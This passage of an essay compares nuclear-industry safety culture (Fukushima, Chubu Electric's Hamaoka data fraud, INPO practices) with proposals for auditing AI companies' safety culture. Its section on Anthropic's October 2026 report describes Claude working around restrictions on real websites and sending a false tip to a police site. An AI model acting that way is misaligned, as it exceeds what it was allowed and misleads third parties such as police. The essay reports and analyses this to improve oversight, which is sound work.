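Complacency is not unique to Japan either. Soviet designers left a known defect in the control rods, and staff at an American plant recorded a dirty reactor lid as clean. The IAEA's experts warned against "distancing through differencing", in which people focus on how another country differs from theirs and so miss what they could learn from it. A preface that blames Japanese habits makes that mistake easier for foreign readers. INPO's 2012 summary of the accident avoided national culture and drew lessons mainly about external hazards and emergency response.

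Defenders of a cultural explanation can drop the claim about national culture and keep the rest. On this view, the fault lay in assumptions that the operator, the regulator and the government shared, and replacing a few executives would have changed little. NISA's conduct supports this, because its officials had no shares in TEPCO and still repeated the company's reasoning. But an explanation that blames everyone can also excuse individuals. In July 2008 Muto had the tsunami estimate and the authority to act on it, so he was responsible for his decision, even though shared assumptions may explain why so few people objected to it.

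Japan's institutions also knew what safety culture was supposed to mean. A government agency had commissioned a Japanese translation of INSAG-4, the IAEA report that defined the term, before 2001, according to a notice on the translation. TEPCO belonged to WANO, which has one of its regional centres in Tokyo. From 2007, NISA had guidelines for checking what companies did to stop their safety culture from declining. Adopting the vocabulary did not prevent the failure. The IAEA's experts found that nobody had evaluated safety culture in the Japanese organizations well enough before the accident to see what needed improving, and added that this was not unique to Japan.

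### The new regulator and the Hamaoka data

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The IAEA (2016) recommended that regulators independently review companies' safety culture programmes. The NRA adopted a statement on safety culture for its own staff in 2015. Since 2020 it has required companies to foster a sound safety culture as part of quality management, and its inspection system is modelled on the American Reactor Oversight Process. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa over security lapses, including a worker's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. It lifted the order in late 2023.

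A more serious case came to light at Hamaoka, a Chubu Electric plant on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to show the NRA how strongly the ground might shake before it could restart two reactors. It told the regulator that it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to their average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a panel of outside lawyers found that staff had instead picked the wave they wanted, then selected 19 others to make it look average. The panel found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

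Suppose 200 simulated waves have an average strength of 100. An engineer who wants a lower figure picks a wave with a strength of 80, then 19 others that average about 80. A reviewer who checks those 20 will find the arithmetic correct. The reviewer would need the other 180 waves, which are not in the file, to see that the result is too low.

The NRA had described Chubu Electric's ground motion figures as "generally appropriate" in 2023, and learned of the problem from an outside source in February 2025 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*). In January 2026 its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the practice "a fabrication of screening data" and said the NRA would suspend its review (Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, 2026). That July, NRA staff found that the company had overwritten data after the investigation began,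 and Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026). The NRA was more independent than NISA and more willing to act, but like NISA it relied on an informant to discover the problem.

The lawyers did not link Chubu Electric's president or chairman directly to the manipulation, but they found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application over the slow review. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* reports that this may have pushed the team into wrongdoing. The president, Kingo Hayashi, admitted "serious problems with our corporate culture and governance". He and the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, announced their resignations in September, and the company withdrew its application.

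As at TEPCO, reporting the true figure could have meant a longer shutdown. The tougher rules after Fukushima may have increased that pressure, because companies now had to satisfy the NRA before restarting a reactor. But the practice may be older than those rules. An unnamed source told Kyodo that it may have begun after a 2009 earthquake shook another Hamaoka reactor beyond its design limits.

Chubu Electric gave the industry minister an improvement plan on 26 November 2026 and announced penalties for seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that a former head of the nuclear civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary. The company asked Katsuno, who was president during the misconduct, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay. It did not penalize Hayashi, who had said in September that the company would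 apply again to restart the two reactors after carrying out its reforms.

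## What proposals for AI companies have taken from nuclear practice

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, must decide whether each new model is safe enough to use and sell. Their tests cannot cover everything a model might do, so safety depends heavily on how staff treat an odd result when a release date is close. Researchers and officials have therefore proposed ways to judge a company's habits as well as its models. Some of these proposals cite the nuclear industry. Others closely resemble what INPO asks of nuclear plants but cite other sources or none.

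### From aviation to nuclear power

The AI literature has drawn its ideas about safety culture from more than one source. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, which teaches that blame is the enemy of safety. Its examples come from aviation and include Boeing, which made unsafe design choices even though its industry was known for its safety culture. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also uses aviation as a model when it argues that reporting risks could strengthen safety culture across AI.

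*Affirmative safety* (2024) puts the burden of proof on the AI company, as INPO's "conservative bias" does at a nuclear plant. Part of the proof could be the company's safety culture. Here the paper borrows directly from the IAEA, which sends international teams to nuclear plants to review such things as leaders' commitment, safety training, risk reporting and resources for safety. The paper suggests that AI companies might have to score well on a similar assessment by independent reviewers. Such scores would need clearer criteria than INSAG's 1991 questions.

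*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also traces the idea of safety culture to the nuclear industry, and reports that some researchers think audits of AI developers' safety culture should be common practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear power, also covers risk management, liability law and the investigation of incidents.

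In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied safety programmes that companies set up for themselves, and drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They made two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies formed. They argue that voluntary programmes can make good use of companies' own expertise. Their evidence included incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories. For nuclear power, though, such evidence cannot easily separate INPO's contribution from that of other changes.

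### The EU's seven signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that these models could cause. Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The experts assumed that the requirement would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code.

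One measure is for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", with seven examples of signs to look for. In such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. People who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to reach unbiased conclusions. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. They use the company's reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and it does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

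Most of this resembles what INPO evaluators look for, but the drafters may not have borrowed it from nuclear power. The measure cites no nuclear source, and banks also use the term "risk culture". The Code also sets a lower standard than INSAG, which wanted safety to be an "overriding priority". The Code calls for people responsible for managing risks to take a "reasoned and balanced approach".

The seven examples are joined with "and/or", so a company does not have to show all of them. A company could claim at least one, and arguably two, if its chief executive presented the safety framework at a staff meeting and it put its whistleblower policy on its website. It could do both without learning whether anyone is afraid to object to a release. A survey is better evidence because its results depend on what staff report, but survey scores at US nuclear plants were only modestly related to performance.

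The Code is more exact about incidents. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model may have led to it. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must eventually add a root cause analysis and any related patterns it has detected, which may include data on near misses. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

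The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply with the Act in other ways. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to demand information, seek access to models and order recalls.

### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

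Under the "reporting culture" indicator, a company would ideally have no credible cases of retaliation in the past 24 months, and at least 70 per cent of staff would agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This standard is clearer than the EU's, but a company can meet it while part of its workforce is afraid, as the imaginary plant with two chilled departments easily would. The index also treats a lack of public leaks as a good sign, on the theory that the company is dealing with problems internally, but staff may also keep quiet because they fear being caught.

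The institute separately scored the companies' whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria. It took most of these from international and EU standards and added some specific to AI. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, although the institute also gave a zero when it had no information.

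A company can have a good policy and still treat its critics badly. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. The index concludes that such conduct undermines Meta's reasonable policy scores. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It examined only what the companies promise in writing. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less for risk culture. Seven scored zero for internal audit, although in 1991 INSAG wanted large nuclear organizations to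 have something similar.

xAI scored 50 per cent for risk culture on this test, the same as Anthropic. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for governance and accountability, and the index reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The company may have changed in between, and the two ratings do not measure the same thing. Still, the gap is large enough to make a written framework look like a poor guide to how a company behaves.

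### Auditors who can attend meetings

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors much more access than outside raters have. Depending on the audit, they might read board minutes and internal reports, interview staff and executives, talk informally with employees and sit in on meetings. The consultants at Davis-Besse in 2003 combined methods in the same way, and what they saw in meetings was less reassuring than their survey results.

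Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more of the company's confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

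The paper bases part of its case for examining organizations on Chernobyl. It quotes the IAEA's finding of "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" as well as flaws in the reactor's design. That is close to INSAG's 1986 account. INSAG later moved much of the blame to the designers and the regulator, which strengthens the paper's argument for auditing whole companies. At an AI company, auditors who examined only the staff who test models could miss the executives who set the release date.

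The table compares nuclear indicators with their nearest equivalents in these texts.

| Nuclear indicator | AI text | Link to nuclear practice | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | *Affirmative safety* | Cites IAEA plant reviews | An independent assessment, possibly with a score |
| Leadership commitment | EU Code | Resembles it, names no nuclear source | Leaders explain the safety framework to staff |
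| Incentives | EU Code | Resembles it, names no nuclear source | Incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Future of Life Institute's index | Resembles it, cites general whistleblowing standards | Written policies, known cases of retaliation, use of non-disparagement agreements |
| Staff surveys | EU Code and the index | Resembles it, no nuclear source for the survey | Anonymous answers, with a 70 per cent benchmark in the index |
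| Incident reporting | EU Code | Resembles it, names no nuclear source | Prompt reports, root causes and patterns of near misses |
| Learning from near misses | Brundage and colleagues | Cites the IAEA on Chernobyl | Internal incident reports, records and interviews |
| Independent internal review | Stelling and colleagues | Adapts practice from nuclear power and other industries | A written commitment to internal audit |
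| Peer evaluation | Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside auditors instead | Cites nuclear safety for culture, not as a model for peer review | Confidential records, interviews and meetings |

Of the nuclear practices, peer evaluation has the weakest equivalent in the proposals for AI companies. INPO's peer evaluators work at other plants, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free of commercial influence, with a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and an auditor. This avoids the leniency that can arise when evaluators expect their hosts to evaluate them one day. It also loses some expertise, because the people who best understand how to train a large model probably work for a competitor. Simpson and colleagues come closer to INPO because they address industry bodies, but an industry body can share advice without inspecting its members.

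### Inspectors, small problems, private ratings and insurance

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators embedded in AI laboratories, much like the NRC's resident inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Resident inspectors have influence partly because the NRC can shut the plant, and embedded evaluators would need similar backing. Being on site may matter less at an AI company, where much of the evidence is in computer logs, but an evaluator who is there every day can still notice when people stop talking as a manager walks in.

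The EU Code and the main US state laws cover small problems less fully than a nuclear plant's corrective action program, which deals with minor faults as well as serious events. The Code's reporting duties apply to serious incidents and include near misses mainly as background to those incidents. According to the index, laws in California and Illinois protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send them monthly updates. If an engineer notices that a safety test failed to run twice in a month, the problem may not meet the standard for a protected report, but INPO would want it recorded.

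AI companies can set up such a program without a law requiring it, and some may already have one. Auditors with the access that Brundage and colleagues propose could check whether staff use it.

The ratings of AI companies described here are public, while INPO keeps its ratings confidential and shares them with chief executives at a closed meeting. Publication lets customers and journalists apply pressure, but it limits the evidence, because companies choose what to disclose. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator see the full audit while the public gets a summary. That would give directors the kind of warning that INPO gave Philadelphia Electric's board, but it would not create the peer pressure that chief executives face at INPO's meeting when their competitors learn that their company ranked last.

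Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover. Companies with good audits might then pay lower premiums. In an essay on nuclear liability, Reddy describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, sent its own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements.

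Reddy doubts that insurers could do this for AI yet. Reactor designs were fairly stable and physics limited how they could fail, but AI systems change quickly and insurers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Courts may also struggle to trace a disaster to a model. If somebody used an AI system's advice in one of several steps towards a biological attack, for example, lawyers would argue over whether the advice had caused it. Reddy suggests that insurers would need standard safety tests, a law that makes liability clearer, and a government guarantee for losses too large for private companies to cover.

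### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from a company's own account. Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, its AI model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

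In July, one version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

INPO divides its trait of identifying and resolving problems into four attributes: identification, evaluation, resolution and trending.

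When identifying problems, INPO expects staff to report them promptly and fully, even if they seem minor. Anthropic disclosed actions that had apparently done little harm, which is to its credit, but at least one took about two months to come to light. The public facts do not show what went wrong in those two months. If nobody looked at the logs, the company needed better monitoring. If someone saw the tip in July and thought it was harmless, the failure was more like the "routine" entries about acid at Davis-Besse. An inspector with access to the company's records could find out which happened.

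Evaluation means finding the cause of a problem and how far it extends. Anthropic looked beyond the Philadelphia case and found others. Even an honest search can miss cases, so to judge whether Anthropic found most of them, an outsider would need to know which logs it searched and how, and would want to check a sample of the logs in which it found nothing wrong. Japan's regulator lacked that kind of check at Hamaoka.

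Resolution is the easiest to assess from outside. Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just the kind that had gone wrong, which stops a model from submitting anything to a police website during a test. But some of the actions happened in internal use, so this could not be the whole remedy. It also prevents Claude from getting around a restriction on a real website, but may not make it less inclined to try.

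To identify trends, INPO wants organizations to look for patterns across many reports. Anthropic's finding that Claude usually worked around a restriction is one such pattern. It is much harder to tell whether such behaviour is becoming more common. Suppose a company's models work around restrictions 60 times in a million tasks, and its monitoring catches 20 per cent of the cases, or 12. The next quarter they do so 40 times in two million tasks, but better monitoring catches 60 per cent, or 24. The company reports twice as many cases even though the true rate has fallen by two-thirds. Only someone who knows the number of tasks and has tested the monitoring can interpret the count.

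Nuclear plants have the same difficulty with rising numbers of reports, but NRC inspectors can read a plant's records and question its staff. At a discussion of recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that AI companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting. Mandatory reporting would make disclosure less dependent on a company's goodwill, but it would not by itself reveal small problems that staff never record.

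### Shared reputation and rare accidents

The best argument for borrowing from nuclear power is that AI companies, like nuclear operators, may all suffer for an accident at one of them. Brundage and colleagues point to the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, when one producer's contaminated baby formula put thousands of babies in hospital. The public distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade afterward. A disaster involving one AI model could turn customers and governments against all of them.

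There are also only about five frontier AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If five equally sized companies all lost business after an accident, each would bear 20 per cent of the loss, compared with about 5 per cent in the earlier example of INPO's 22 members. Each would therefore have more to gain from preventing an accident at a rival, and fewer rivals to persuade.

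After China's tainted milk scandal, parents turned to foreign milk, so some producers gained. Customers might likewise leave a disgraced AI company for a competitor, which would weaken the competitor's reason to help prevent the accident. Companies would have a stronger common interest in preventing accidents if the government responded to one by restricting them all. Companies in other countries could still damage the industry's reputation without belonging to any American industry body, and four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are Chinese or European.

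The possibility of rare, severe accidents is another reason to examine safety culture. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from accidents one at a time. Companies would then have to learn from small failures and from how people respond to them. This is a good reason to look for early signs, but it leaves open which signs are reliable.

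### Measurement, speed and competition

Nuclear researchers could compare survey scores with the number of scrams, which every US plant counts. The AI industry has no agreed equivalent. A company could count how often its models evade a restriction, but the models, their tasks and the monitoring may all change within months, and each company would count differently. A common definition would help, as would an outside body that tests every company's monitoring with the same planted cases. Until then, a high culture score shows that an AI company has certain habits, but the claim that those habits make its models safer has to rely on experience in other industries.

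Rapid change also makes assessments go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about a system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automatic monitoring of software, reviews after major events, and occasional deep assessments of slower-moving matters such as safety culture. On this reasoning, rapid technical change is less of an obstacle to assessing culture than to testing models. But a company that has doubled its staff in a year may need to be reassessed sooner, because half its people learned their habits elsewhere.

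Another objection is that nobody can install a culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system. According to this objection, culture affects which actions people see as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but does not carry them out. INSAG had a similar worry in 1991 about practices that people apply "mechanically". An AI company could copy all of INPO's traits into its handbook and still promote only the managers who release models on time. That is a reason to check promotions as well as handbooks, as INSAG did in its questions.

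Competition is probably a harder problem than any of these. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits, and some cited what competitors might do. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies measure their risks relative to their competitors' risks, which could let standards slip across the industry.

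Defenders of an INPO for AI can reply that companies need one another's assurances because they compete. The index reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that the head of Google DeepMind would support a pause only if the other leading companies also stopped, on terms everyone could verify. A trusted inspection body could help verify such a pause.

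INPO had less success persuading plant owners when safety meant giving up output. Peer pressure could work well in getting AI companies to fix unreliable models, since doing so may please their customers. But postponing a profitable model for several months is more like closing a plant that appears to be running well.

Antitrust law adds to the difficulty. When US utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state regulators approved. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers. If their chief executives met to compare unreleased models and agreed to delay some of them, competition authorities might treat the agreement as illegal. The companies could reduce that risk by having an independent body collect the findings without details of prices, customers or release plans. But safety often has to compete with the release date, so an evaluator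 who could not discuss that date would miss some of the most useful evidence. Lawmakers could also write a narrow exemption for safety work.

### Who would stand behind the peers?

At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. An AI industry body in the United States would have no comparable regulator to back it up. Third Way, a Washington think tank, points out that companies submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation voluntarily, and that the centre's budget is $15 million. A plan OpenAI published in June 2026 would make the centre's evaluations mandatory before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that under the plan, the centre could not block a model, and a company could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

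Yet the US government does stop some models. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it had not specified. The Future of Life Institute describes a case from June in which the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend a model called Fable 5 within days of its release. The government therefore has some of the NRC's power but, unlike the NRC, has not published what it expects, which makes it hard for companies to tell which habits to change to keep their next model from being stopped.

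The EU has published more of its expectations, and its Commission has formal powers to enforce the AI Act. The Commission would also need enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and supervised by the government, certify AI companies that choose to take part. In return, those companies would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Losing a certificate could therefore be expensive, which would give a certifier more leverage than INPO had over Philadelphia Electric's executives.

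That bargain conflicts with the hope that insurers will make AI companies safer. A company with less to fear from lawsuits has less reason to buy insurance, and insurers have less reason to send engineers to inspect it. Certifiers would have to do much of that inspection, and would need rules to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient certifier.
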